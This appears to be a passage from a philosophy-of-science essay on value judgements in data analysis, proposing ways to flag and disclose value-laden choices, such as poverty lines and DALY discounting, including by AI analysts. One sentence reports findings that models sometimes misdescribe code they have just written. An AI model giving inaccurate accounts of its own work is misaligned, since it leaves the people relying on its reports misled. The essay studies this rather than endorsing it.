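Nagel said that his distinction didn't depend on any theory of what value judgements are. In *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*, Franco recounts Robert Alexander's 1974 objection that some philosophers think value judgements can follow from facts. Franco illustrates it with Philippa Foot's example of rudeness. Calling someone rude expresses disapproval, but a speaker who grants that he caused offence by showing a lack of respect can't deny that he was rude. Some cases of poverty seem similar. It would be odd to write "if poverty means being unable to buy food, this starving family is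 poor". I don't need an "if" where nobody disagrees, and adding one suggests a controversy that doesn't exist. This is a reason to require a *live* alternative in a flag.

Alexandrova mostly does not object to steps 1 to 3. She points out that choosing what goes after the "if" still takes a value judgement. Scientists could borrow the definition used by the community they study, but people within a community disagree, and any rule for settling their disagreement is itself a value judgement. She also argues that scientists cannot use every definition.

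Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that scientists could adopt the majority's definition, or report how many people accept each one, without bringing in values of their own. They could also pick a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet. If they pick one because they find it important, their values influence what they study, which Nagel had always allowed. Peters adds that one could treat defining terms as a step before science begins, which would leave the science itself free of values.

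Peters is right that choosing a definition resembles choosing a topic, provided readers understand that the topic is incomes below 10. But most readers want to know about poverty. An analyst who prints only the first of the two conditionals writes something true and neutral, but doesn't tell readers that poverty rose by the European Union's usual measure. The value judgement then lies in choosing which sentences to print. Majority rule has a similar problem. If most citizens hold one view of poverty and most poor people hold another, someone has to decide whose view counts. For this purpose, it matters little whether we call that decision part of science.

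Alexandrova also argues that value choices arise throughout a study, not only at the start, which casts doubt on step 4. Researchers on child well-being have to distinguish healthy parental involvement from unhealthy. Researchers who see divorce as a transformation as well as a loss will study how people cope years later, not just their initial shock and loneliness. If scientists had to hand every such question to philosophers, they would have to keep consulting them during the study.

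Peters says least about this objection. His closest answer is that if scientists define their concepts at the start and keep the definitions in view, their conclusions hold relative to those definitions, whatever anyone's values are. Risjord and colleagues support a similar view. Once sociologists had defined hypersegregation, they could choose formulas, take figures from the census and do the arithmetic without relying on their moral views about segregation. Alexandrova can accept this, since she too wants scientists to test a claim impartially once they have made all the value decisions. The disagreement is over how many of those decisions there are and whether anyone can anticipate them. Working with census counts leaves few to make after the concepts are defined, while a study of divorce probably leaves many.

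Alexandrova's remaining objection is that a division of labour, with scientists handling facts and others handling values, wastes what scientists know about values. Developmental psychologists think attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans in institutions. She also takes an example from Anderson's *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, in which divorce researchers came to their view by learning about the consequences of divorce. Peters answers that philosophers and democratic decision-makers would be doing their job badly if they ignored such knowledge.

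That is true, but it assumes they will do their job well. Holroyd offers a more practical answer in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, an essay in a student philosophy journal: scientists can argue for their preferred definition elsewhere in the article and keep only the conclusion conditional. A flag can also include such an argument. For example, a psychologist can add a sentence on why she included attachment, so the reader gets both her expertise and the alternative.

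Peters also concludes that the conditional form already deals with Alexandrova's two dangers. It prevents inattention by keeping the definition in view, as long as the scientist states it at the outset and again in her conclusions. It counteracts imposition because a scientist who isn't allowed to claim that one definition is best can't impose it on anyone.

Peters seems mostly right about inattention, but the "if" clause has to give the definition that the study used. Alexandrova and Peters both restate a published claim that happiness is not always conducive to well-being. In her version, well-being means good functioning, which fits the original article's evidence that positive emotions can harm problem solving, social bonds and mental health. In his, it means life satisfaction. He only wanted to illustrate the form, but his version is a different claim that needs different evidence, and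 a reader couldn't tell that from the wording.

The case that conditional claims prevent imposition is weaker. A government that measures well-being by mood alone can make every result conditional on that definition, without claiming the definition is best, but ministers will still use the only figure they have. In a footnote, Peters considers a similar case, where a small elite does research based on an obscure theory of well-being. He allows that this might be morally wrong but says it needn't be a failure of objectivity. He may be right, but the conditional form still wouldn't prevent the moral wrong.

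Holroyd himself holds that scientists should restate their claims conditionally even though science remains value-laden. In his example, an economist measures class by asking people which class they belong to and finds that it is correlated with lifetime saving. If she reports only that "class" predicts saving, a later researcher who defines class by occupation may build on a result that doesn't apply. If she includes her definition, he can see that it differs from his and test whether the correlation also holds for occupation. This benefit doesn't depend on who is right about value-free science, and it would be larger where AI analysts build on one another's findings in bulk.

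A conditional restatement is a good way to write part of a flag. It gives the term and its operationalisation and makes clear that the finding depends on them. The rest of the flag has to state the value judgement, the alternative and the effect on the result.

### Three hard cases

One index of child well-being combines infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. Alexandrova notes that no researcher thinks these are child well-being itself. They are only indicators of it, and researchers usually leave open what it is. Restating a finding as "If this index measures child well-being, child well-being rose" is easy and meets Peters's requirement, but the reader learns nothing about the values involved. Alexandrova would ask the researchers for at least an outline of what child well-being is.

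Until they provide one, an analyst can work out what the index implies. Suppose it is a simple average of vaccination, attendance and infant survival, all in percentages. If vaccination rises by 6 points, attendance falls by 3 and survival stays the same, the index rises by 1. If attendance counts double, the index doesn't move, and if it counts triple, the index falls by 0.6. Equal weights imply that a percentage point of school attendance is worth as much as a percentage point of infant survival. Hardly anyone who saw that written down would defend it, which is a good reason for a flag to include it.

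Defining well-being as the satisfaction of preferences raises a different difficulty, because people want some things that they wish they didn't want. Economists who use this definition therefore call the desires that should count "clean" preferences. They might then say "if well-being is the satisfaction of clean preferences, a tobacco tax increases well-being". But a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to quit, and deciding which desire is clean requires a value judgement. That judgement is inside the "if" clause, where the conditional form was supposed to make it harmless.

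Defining "clean" as "what people would want after careful reflection" leaves "careful" undefined. Holroyd discusses a general version of this problem, due to David Ludwig, in which every definition contains terms that need defining in turn. He replies that scientists can add a second or third "if" for the terms that matter most, and that they needn't eliminate every value judgement to benefit from eliminating some. A data analysis also has a natural stopping point, because its code must contain a rule for keeping or dropping each answer, such as "ignore the desire to smoke if the person has tried to quit". A flag that quotes the rule shows readers what "clean" meant in practice, even if what it ought to mean remains open to debate.

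Headlines are the hardest case for Peters, since his defence works only if the conclusions people read keep the "if". "If poverty means income below 10, poverty fell" will probably become "Poverty fell" in a press release, and an AI system summarising the paper might shorten it in the same way. Nagel conceded that careful reformulations are often too unwieldy for a large and unequally prepared audience. Peters acknowledges that scientists and science communicators still often leave out their operationalisations.

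One remedy is to avoid the thick word. "Fewer households have incomes under 10" has no "if" that could be dropped, but it also leaves out why the result matters. For a result that changes direction depending on the poverty measure, the headline could instead be "Poverty fell against a fixed line but rose relative to typical incomes". An editor could still shorten this to "Poverty fell against a fixed line", but only by removing half of the finding.

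### When the author is an AI system

Alexandrova worries about wasting the knowledge of an author who has learned about values by studying the facts. A language model has never worked with orphans, but it has been trained on a great deal of writing by people who have, and can often reproduce their reasons. Whether or not this amounts to normative knowledge, an AI analyst that includes attachment in a measure of child well-being can give the reason in the flag. A psychologist can then check whether the research supports it, so little is lost by keeping the finding itself conditional.

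The human researcher's knowledge is at greater risk. In Anthropic's experiment, some of the expert analysts who chose the outcome measure their agent favoured would no doubt have chosen it anyway, but others may have had reasons to prefer a different measure and never used them. A flag would help these analysts more before the agent runs the analysis than in the finished report.

The meaning of "the author's values" is less clear for an AI system. A human researcher's politics exist apart from any one study, so declaring them gives readers some information about choices they can't see. An AI agent's apparent politics may come from its instructions. Miao and colleagues produced pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents from the same model by changing a short paragraph in the prompt. Readers would learn more from that paragraph than from a declaration that "the author favours immigration",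 which would only describe it vaguely.

A model could still have values in the sense of a stable tendency. Suppose testers gave it a hundred datasets with neutral prompts and it measured poverty against a fixed line in ninety of them. Anyone reading many studies by that model would want to know this but couldn't learn it from any single report, so it belongs in the model's published documentation.

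The flag on a finding should describe what the definition presupposes and leave out what the author believes. "A fixed line treats poverty as having too little to buy necessities" is true whoever drew the line, and readers can check in the code that the analysis used one. "I chose a fixed line because necessities matter most" is a claim about the model's motives, which readers can't confirm from the code. Zhang and Coston found that models sometimes misdescribe even the code they have just written.

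## Which value presuppositions need a flag

The calculation for the five households involves value choices besides the poverty line. It counts each household once, however many people live there, and it ignores savings. Each of these choices could have its own five-part flag, and a full-sized study contains many more. Elliott points out in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that logic and evidence often leave open how scientists should collect data, sort what they observe into categories, build models and set standards of evidence. No report could flag every such choice and stay readable, so an analyst needs a way to decide which ones to flag.

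The philosopher Joyce Havstad has raised the problem, for science generally, that if values influence nearly every judgement, saying so doesn't help anyone find the risky decisions that most need attention. P. D. Magnus replied in a blog post, *The Scope and Force of Epistemic Risk* (2016), that the decisions that need attention are those where the values are significant, though he admitted that this is not very informative. He then listed some ways values can be significant. People may disagree about the costs and benefits, or about whether these are vital or trivial. Their judgements about evidence may not reflect their own values. Or they may see no problem only because they haven't made the value judgements they ought to make.

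### A test based on the reader's decision

We can make "significant" more precise by asking whether a different choice would lead the reader to a different decision. Let *v* be the choice the analyst made and *v*′ an admissible alternative, meaning one defensible enough to deserve a place in the report. Let *r* be the result that follows from a choice, and *d* the rule that takes a reader from a result to a decision. Then *v* needs a flag if there is at least one admissible *v*′ for which

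*d*(*r*(*v*′)) ≠ *d*(*r*(*v*)).

The decision can be a conclusion, such as believing that the programme worked. The formula compares decisions rather than results because results nearly always differ at least slightly.

Suppose a minister will redesign the anti-poverty programme if poverty rose and keep it otherwise. Poverty fell when measured against the fixed line of 10 but rose when measured against the line at 60% of the median, so the choice of line determines her decision and needs a flag.

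Another choice is whether to count the poor at all. A count treats a household just below the line the same as one with no income. The poverty gap index also takes into account how far each household falls short:

*G* = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*z* − *y*)/*z* over all poor households,

where *z* is the poverty line, *y* is a poor household's income and *N* is the number of households, poor or not. Before the programme, the households on 5 and 9 were 5 and 1 below the fixed line, so the index was (0.5 + 0.1)/5 = 0.12. Afterwards only the household on 7 was below it, by 3, and the index was 0.3/5 = 0.06. With the relative line, the index started at 0.06, because one household was 2.2 below a line of 7.2. It ended at 0.10, because two households were 5 and 1 below a line of 12.

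| Poverty line | Number of poor households | Gap index | Minister's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 2, then 1 | 0.12, then 0.06 | Keep the programme |
| 60% of the median | 1, then 2 | 0.06, then 0.10 | Redesign it |

Changing the poverty line reverses the minister's decision whichever measure of poverty she uses, but changing the measure never does. She therefore needs a flag on the line but not on the measure, even though choosing a measure involves a value judgement about whether the depth of poverty matters.

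This holds only for this finding. If the analyst had set the poverty line at 50% of the median, the number of poor households would have stayed at one, but the gap index would have risen from 0.03 to 0.06. The minister would then keep the programme if she saw the count and redesign it if she saw the index, so the choice of measure would need a flag. An analyst therefore can't rely on a fixed list of choices to flag and has to try the alternatives for each finding.

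The outcome of the test also depends on which alternatives the analyst tries. An analyst that tried only fixed poverty lines would never see poverty rise, and would conclude that the line needed no flag. Magnus observes that judging the costs and benefits to be small is itself a value judgement, and so is judging that a choice needs no flag. No rule for selecting flags can avoid this, but an analyst can at least record which alternatives it tried, so that others can notice any it missed.

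### Choices that matter only together

Suppose a job scheme raises the average family's earnings by 5 a week. Some people would deduct the 3 that the family now spends on childcare. Some would value the parents' lost free time at 3 and deduct that. Either deduction alone leaves a gain of 2, but making both leaves a loss of 1.

A reader who supports the scheme as long as families gain would still support it after either change alone. An analyst who tested one choice at a time would therefore flag neither, even though anyone who cares about both childcare and free time should conclude that families lost out. Liu and colleagues tested choices one at a time in the cancer papers, so they could have missed cases like this.

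The same four possible analyses could also produce no flags, one or two, depending on where the analyst started. An analyst who had already deducted childcare would report a gain of 2, find that valuing free time turns it into a loss, and flag that choice. An analyst who had made both deductions would report a loss of 1, find that dropping either turns it into a gain, and flag both.

The remedy is to apply the test to sets of choices and look for the smallest sets that change the decision when the analyst switches all their members. The flag then describes the set:

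> Families gained 5 a week, counting all their extra pay as a gain. Deducting either childcare costs or the value of lost free time would leave a gain of 2. Deducting both would leave a loss of 1.

The number of sets to check grows quickly. With ten choices that have two options each, there are 10 ways to switch one choice, 45 ways to switch two, and 1,024 possible analyses in all. An AI analyst can run that many if each takes only a few seconds. Otherwise it can stop at pairs, though it may then miss a larger set. That risk is smaller when a few choices account for most of the disagreement.

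### Readers with different decisions

The rule *d* depends on the reader. If the job scheme costs 3 a week per family, a treasury official might support it only if families gain more than 3. Either deduction alone reduces the gain from 5 to 2, which would change her decision, so she needs a separate flag on each choice.

Suppose another reader is a charity that uses the fixed line and has 1 unit of income to give away before the programme starts. Giving it to the household on 9 brings that household up to the line and reduces the number of poor households from two to one. Giving it to the household on 5 leaves the number at two. Either gift lowers the gap index by 0.02. A charity that relies on the count will therefore help the better-off household, while one that relies on the index has no reason to prefer that household. The choice of measure needs a flag for the charity, although the minister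 could do without one.

An analyst has to limit flags to choices that could change a decision it can reasonably expect a reader to make. Flagging every choice that could change some imaginable reader's decision would amount to flagging everything, because a decision threshold can fall between any two different numbers. Anticipating decisions should be easier for an AI analyst that works for one person and can ask her what she is deciding than for someone writing a journal article, who can't ask the readers.

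When readers' values differ by degree, the flag can give the point at which the decision changes. Hicks, in a review of the collection *Exploring Inductive Risk*, describes a chapter on clinical trials that count "death or non-fatal heart attack or re-hospitalization" as a single outcome. A treatment could do well on such a measure by preventing many heart attacks while slightly increasing deaths. Suppose that among 1,000 patients on the old drug there are 20 deaths and 80 non-fatal heart attacks, and among 1,000 on the new one there are 25 deaths and 55 non-fatal heart attacks. The combined total falls from 100 to 80. If one death is as bad as *w* non-fatal heart attacks, the harm changes by 5*w* − 25, so the new drug is better only if *w* is below 5. The analyst can tell readers in one sentence that the new drug is worse for anyone who thinks a death is more than five times as bad as a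 non-fatal heart attack, without having to guess how each reader weighs the two.

Planners who face deep uncertainty also begin with the decision. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes robust decision-making, a method that examines many scenarios and objectives to improve decisions rather than predictions.

A poverty figure calculated for the minister may also end up in a comparison of countries, or in a dataset that another AI agent uses years later. Brown notes in *For Values in Science* that the usual argument for making scientists weigh the consequences of error covers only consequences they can foresee. That seems a fair limit on what we can blame an analyst for, but it doesn't help the later reader. A file published with the report would help if it listed the definitions used, the alternatives tried and the result under each. For the five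 households this would take only a few lines. The flags in the text could then cover the decisions the analyst expects, and a later user could apply a different *d* to the file.

### Descriptions that wrong people

Some value choices do harm without changing anyone's decision. A trial might score a year of life in a wheelchair as 0.7 of a year in full health. If one treatment comes out ahead whatever the score, the score is not decision-relevant. But the report still counts a wheelchair user's year as worth 30% less than that of someone in full health, and many wheelchair users would have good reason to reject that. Alexandrova calls this imposition.

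The wording of a finding can have a similar effect. In another chapter that Hicks reviews, Powers discusses research that calls the effects of hormone-disrupting chemicals "demasculinization". Powers sees a trade-off, because the word reinforces the assumption that heterosexuality is the norm but is also vivid and politically effective. A regulator might restrict the same chemicals whichever word the researchers used.

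So an analyst should also flag a finding when the people it describes have good reason to reject the description. The analyst can't calculate this as it can a gap index, and somebody may have to ask those people. But a flag may be the wrong remedy, since it repeats the description. If one treatment is better whatever the score, the analyst can say so and leave out the 0.7.

### Other rules for disclosure

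The simplest alternative to the decision test is to disclose everything. This doesn't rely on the analyst's judgement about what matters, but it would give the household on 9 and the rounding of a percentage the same prominence unless someone sorted them. A full list fits better in the published file.

A more selective rule is to disclose only the contested presuppositions. This would cover the poverty line and the choice between the count and the gap index, since economists disagree about both. Alexandrova leans this way, as she thinks scientists should say which conception of well-being each measure presupposes even when their result holds under all of them. This makes sense because readers otherwise can't tell whether an analyst checked the alternatives or never noticed them. A sentence in the methods section would be enough, without a flag beside the headline result.

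The rule misses choices nobody has objected to yet. A widely used algorithm measured patients' need by cost, which was once an ordinary choice. An analyst looking for controversy then might have found none, even though sick patients were losing places to healthier ones. Magnus describes this kind of case, in which people see no problem because they haven't made the value judgements they ought to make.

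A third rule is to disclose only departures from convention, on the assumption that readers expect the usual definitions, as specialists may. But the World Bank's fixed poverty line and the European Union's relative one are both conventional, so two analysts could reach opposite conclusions without either having to flag their choice. An AI analyst that always picks the most common measure in its training data would almost never have to flag anything.

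British law used to judge doctors by a rule of this kind. A doctor had told a patient enough about a treatment's risks if a responsible body of doctors would have said no more. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention the risk because she believed most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The judges objected that under the old rule, what a patient learned could depend on how much respect her doctor thought patients were owed.

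Under the new rule, a risk is material, and the doctor must take reasonable care to disclose it, if either of two conditions holds:

1. The risk would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position.
2. The doctor knows, or ought to know, that it would probably matter to this particular patient.

The decision test gives the same result in Mrs Montgomery's case, since her doctor withheld the information because it would change what patients chose. An analyst would make the same mistake by leaving out the relative poverty line for fear that readers would draw the wrong conclusion. The two conditions also suggest that an analyst should flag what would matter to a reasonable reader of the report, and add whatever it knows would matter to the person who requested the report. But the court warned that a percentage alone can't settle whether a risk is material, because that also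 depends on how the risk would affect the patient's life and what the alternatives are.

American securities law has a similar test, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC's shareholders had voted to sell the company's assets to a firm that owned 34% of its voting shares. One shareholder sued because the statement sent to voters left out facts about the buyer's control of TSC and the fairness of the terms. The lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low, because companies afraid of being sued could bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

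However, the shareholder did not have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations. In this respect materiality is broader than the decision test. Deducting childcare costs from the gains of the job scheme would cut them from 5 to 2. A reader who supports any gain would still support the scheme, but she would surely want to know about the cut. The court's reasoning applies to her too. It resolved doubts in shareholders' favour because nobody can determine with certainty what they would have done with better information, and an analyst is usually just as unsure about a reader's *d*.

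The rules give different answers about three choices discussed so far:

| What to disclose | Fixed or relative poverty line | Count or gap index (minister's decision) | Cost as a measure of need, before anyone objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| What is contested | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Departures from convention | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| What is material | Flag | Probably no flag | Flag |
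| What changes the decision | Flag | No flag | Flag |

The last two rules mostly agree and work well together. The decision test is a good minimum because an analyst can run it and someone else can repeat it. The materiality rule covers cases the test narrowly misses, such as a gain that shrinks by more than half, but it takes judgement to apply.

### Leaving value choices to decision-makers

An analyst who flags a choice leaves it partly to the reader. Some people who advise governments would like to leave all disputed value choices to others. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) set out a version of this approach, which they call the pragmatic-enlightened model. They say it already guides, to some extent, the part of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that assesses ways to limit climate change.

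The model relies on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that we can't evaluate goals separately from the means of reaching them. Researchers and the people affected first define the problem together. The researchers then work out several policy pathways, each with its own goals, means and likely consequences, and state the disputed value judgements behind them. The public debates the pathways, and politicians choose among them. Later, the researchers study what happened. Edenhofer and Kowarsch compare the researchers to mapmakers and the politicians to navigators.

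In their hypothetical example, a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and uses carbon taxes and renewable energy subsidies. These policies lead to heavy use of bioenergy. Growing the crops changes how land is used, which may release more greenhouse gases and raise food prices. Once people see this, they may add food security to their goals or even reconsider the 2°C target. By showing these effects, the researchers inform a choice about values and leave that choice to others.

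Havstad and Matthew Brown argue that researchers can't leave all such choices to politicians. In Hicks's summary, their objection is "choice amplification", meaning that there are too many possible pathways for anyone to narrow them to a usable set without making value-laden decisions. For example, if ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 pathways and the politicians see four, someone has already ruled out the other 1,020. Brown adds that decisions made early in a study may have different consequences from the final policy choice. He thinks scientists might be able to defer a few value-laden decisions, but not all.

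Scientists could instead hedge their claims until nobody could dispute them. In Elliott's example, they tell a regulator that some data provide evidence that a chemical "might possibly be carcinogenic". This is unlikely to be wrong, but it doesn't much help the regulator decide whether to ban the chemical. How far to hedge therefore depends partly on how much the regulator needs to know, which is another value judgement.

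Brown argues that scientists who report only the probability of a hypothesis still have to decide whether they are sure enough of that probability, and so on without end. This argument is weaker for definitions, because there is no uncertainty about how many of the five households have incomes below 10. An analyst can report the result under several lines and let the minister choose among them, but it still has to choose which lines to show.

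Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept more of this than their critics' label of "deferral" suggests. They hold that science always involves values, and they warn that selecting pathways can introduce bias, quoting a political scientist's remark that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They want policymakers and other stakeholders to help select the pathways, which should reflect the values people disagree about. *Climate Science Advice and Values*, a 2024 student thesis, similarly concludes that the model fails because of complexity and the values in each decision, but that participation could fix some of its problems. Participation probably helps, although people can only comment on choices they have been shown.

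In *Inductive risk*, Dressel defends part of the older ideal by arguing that a perfect scientist in an idealised setting might not need to make such value judgements. An AI analyst comes closer to this perfect scientist than a human team does in one respect, since it may be able to compute all 1,024 pathways. But the politicians can't read them all, so the analyst still has to choose which ones to show them.

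An analyst can leave *some* value choices to the reader, and the decision test is one way to pick which ones. The analyst makes the rest and should be ready to defend them. When the analyst is an AI system, the researcher who signs the paper has to defend those choices, and she can defend only the ones she knows about. The AI system should therefore give her a longer list of value choices than it gives her readers.

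## Reporting a finding under several definitions

An analyst who wants to leave a value choice to readers has to show them what follows from each option. For the five households, a table with two rows is enough. One row shows poverty falling against the fixed line, and the other shows it rising against the relative line. Readers who have already settled on a definition of poverty can use the row that fits it, and other readers can see why the choice of definition matters.

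Researchers with hundreds of results use a specification curve instead. They plot the estimates from lowest to highest, left to right, each with its margin of error. Underneath, they draw a grid with a row for every option, such as "fixed line" or "relative line", and mark the options used for each estimate. If the marks for relative lines cluster at the right-hand end, the choice of line strongly affects the result. Miao and colleagues drew such a curve for the immigration question from 4,392 analyses that AI agents had run and an AI reviewer had passed. About 71% of the estimates were negative, but the curve had statistically significant negative estimates at the left end and statistically significant positive ones at the right.

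If a result is the same under every definition, people with different values can accept it. Alexandrova calls this "objectivity on the cheap". Her example is child well-being, where researchers try to measure conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people. Such conditions should count as good on any major theory of well-being, though she adds that this is only a hope. The agreement also covers only the definitions that researchers tried.

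If the results differ, a reader's verdict depends on her values, but only if each measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Results can also differ because a measure is faulty, which is partly why they differed in the best-known case.

### Income and well-being

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. To measure how people evaluated their lives, Gallup asked them to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. To measure emotional well-being, it asked whether they had experienced happiness, enjoyment, worry, sadness, stress and other feelings the day before.

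| Measure | Household income of $90,000–120,000, compared with $60,000–90,000 | Over $120,000, compared with $90,000–120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation (0 to 10) | 0.23 higher | 0.23 higher |
| Positive emotion | 0.8 percentage points more | No clear difference |
| Worry and sadness | 1.3 percentage points less | No clear difference |
| Stress | No clear difference | No clear difference |

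Kahneman and Deaton found that people's evaluations of their lives kept improving as income rose, but their emotions stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. They concluded that high income "buys life satisfaction but not happiness". Their result is Alexandrova's example of a finding that fails the invariance check.

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) then reported the opposite result for emotions. Killingsworth had prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Each doubling of income went with about the same gain in average happiness, which was still rising well beyond $200,000.

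Both studies were trying to measure the same thing, so a disagreement about the nature of well-being couldn't explain their conflicting results. Killingsworth and Kahneman therefore looked for the cause together, with Mellers as facilitator and without Deaton. Their paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), reanalysed the phone data and found the plateau only among the least happy 15–20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 for incomes up to $100,000 and 0.34 above that, which was too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, it hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

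Killingsworth and colleagues traced the mistake in the 2010 study to Gallup's yes-or-no questions. In the higher income groups, the average score for positive emotion was 89% of the maximum, so the questions couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones and in effect measured unhappiness. They compare the questions to a test of mental functioning that nearly all healthy elderly people pass, which can measure how severe someone's dementia is but is little use for measuring differences among healthy people.

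For most people, then, emotions and life evaluations both improve with income, and Alexandrova's example no longer clearly fails her check. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, also finds that emotional well-being rises with GDP, and suggests that poor measures may partly explain why earlier studies found little relationship. The question is still open, since *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* lists several analyses of American time-use data and a German household survey that found no link between income and daily happiness. Either way, an analyst who reports a finding under two definitions should also say how well each measure works, because readers may otherwise mistake a flaw in a questionnaire for a disagreement about values.

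The reanalysis also raised a different value question, about whose happiness matters. The figures for incomes above $100,000 would give some encouragement to a government that wants to raise average happiness, but almost none to one that mainly wants to relieve misery. Neither should expect large gains, because the figures compare different people rather than show the effects of a pay rise, and median happiness at $15,000 and at $250,000 differed by only about five points out of 100.

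### Official figures with and without a value judgement

Health statisticians have reported results under rival value judgements for decades. They often measure the harm a disease does in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, weighted by severity. They can also apply discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future, and age weighting, which gives more weight to years lived at some ages than at others. In early studies, the age weights peaked at around 25.

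At the usual discount rate of 3%, a healthy year gained ten years from now counts 26% less than one gained today, as *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* explains. For a death that costs someone *L* years of life, the discounted loss at an annual rate *r* is

(1 − e^(−*rL*))/*r*.

With discounting, the 80 years a child loses count as about 30, and the 20 years an older person loses count as about 15. The child's death therefore counts twice as much as the older person's, rather than four times as much. Suppose one disease kills one such child a year and another kills three such older people. The childhood disease does more harm without discounting (80 years lost against 60) but less with it (30 against 45).

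*Quantifying the burden of disease due to premature mortality in Hong Kong* reports the years of life lost there under all four combinations:

| Adjustment | Change in total years of life lost |
|---|---|
| None | (baseline) |
| 3% discounting | −25.5% |
| Age weights | −33.7% |
| Both | −51.6% |

Each adjustment shrinks the unit, so a smaller total doesn't matter much by itself. A health department would care more about which diseases rank highest, and in Hong Kong the age weights considerably changed the leading causes of early death. But *Environmental Burden of Disease in Europe*, which compared nine environmental risks in six countries, found that their ranking barely changed with or without the adjustments. A reader setting priorities would therefore need a flag on the age weights in Hong Kong, but probably not on those in the European study.

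The Global Burden of Disease project, the main international source of DALY figures, originally published its estimates with and without the adjustments. According to *A scoping review of burden of disease studies estimating disability-adjusted life years*, it did so because the adjustments reflect social preferences for which there is no single correct answer. It dropped both adjustments in its 2010 edition to make DALYs simpler to calculate and interpret, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*.

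The figures without adjustments still contain a value judgement, because counting every year equally, regardless of who lives it or when, is also a moral position. *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*, a World Health Organization page, describes the measure as built on egalitarian principles. Many people would defend that position. The European study left out both adjustments because discounting disadvantages children and future generations, and age weighting gives less value to the lives of children and the elderly. But readers of the main figures now see only one of the four rows.

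The social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, also depends heavily on how much weight future harm is given. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it at $120, $190 or $340 a tonne for emissions in 2020, using discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5% respectively. A regulation that costs $150 for every tonne it prevents would be worthwhile at the two lower rates but not at the highest. The first Trump administration also reported results at more than one rate, but it used 3% and 7% and counted only harm within the United States, and all its central figures were below $10. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency group that had set the government's estimates and told the EPA to consider dropping the figure from regulatory decisions.

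Both administrations printed several figures side by side, but no figure in one set was close to any figure in the other. The choice of what to include had therefore largely determined the answer before readers saw either set.

### Why stop at three definitions?

Alexandrova objects to the idea that scientists could avoid value judgements by reporting a separate conditional claim for each definition. For well-being, they might report one claim each for mood, life satisfaction and flourishing, but some traditions define well-being as knowledge of God or a meditative state. Nobody can study every such view, and leaving one out requires a judgement about how plausible it is.

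Peters suggests ways to choose without making that judgement, such as adopting the majority's definition or one that nobody has studied yet. These work better for choosing what to study than for choosing what to report, since a definition isn't worth reporting just because nobody has studied it. He also suggests reporting how many people hold each definition. This would help readers, but an analyst would still have to decide what share is too small to mention.

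Alexandrova's own check can also cover only some theories. For child well-being, she has in mind the main ones current in Western societies. That is consistent with her position, since she never wanted to keep value judgements out of science, but a study of Buddhist monks would need a different list. On either view, somebody has to choose which definitions to include, and readers need to know how they were chosen.

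Reporting every result separately can also be impractical, since ten two-way choices give 1,024 results and ten three-way choices give 59,049. But most choices in a typical analysis are technical. If only two of the ten two-way choices involve values, the 1,024 results fall into four groups of 256, one for each combination of those two choices. The analyst can then report one row per group, showing how many of its 256 results point in the same direction.

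It may seem simpler to count all the results and report what most of them show. But the count depends on how finely the analyst divides each idea of poverty. Here are two sets of eleven poverty lines, applied to the five households:

| Lines tried | Poverty fell | No change | Poverty rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed lines (every whole number from 6 to 15) and one relative line (60% of the median) | 7 | 3 | 1 |
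| One fixed line (10) and ten relative lines (40% to 85% of the median, in steps of 5 points) | 1 | 5 | 5 |

An analyst with the first set could truthfully write that poverty fell under seven of eleven definitions and rose under only one, and an analyst with the second that it rose under five and fell under only one. Neither would have learned anything about the programme beyond what the original two rows show.

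### Rules for choosing the alternatives

An analyst could include the definitions in official use, those the affected people hold, those that differ in substance, or those that produce the widest range of verdicts. Each of these rules could go wrong in three ways. Giving two definitions a row each can make them look equally well supported when they aren't (false balance). A fringe definition can take up space and confuse readers. The definition listed first may look like the real finding, with the others as qualifications.

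| Rule | False balance | Fringe definitions | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In official use | Small risk, since an institution stands behind each one | Mostly excluded, along with new objections | Probably the established measure |
| Held by affected people | Some risk, unless the table gives the size of each group | Included if the people concerned hold them | The largest group's, if the analyst knows the sizes |
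| Different in substance | Some risk, since a popular view and an obscure one get a row each | Not excluded | Left open |
| Widest range of verdicts | Large risk, since one outlier gets as much space as everything else | Encouraged, since odd definitions can give extreme results | The highest or the lowest result |

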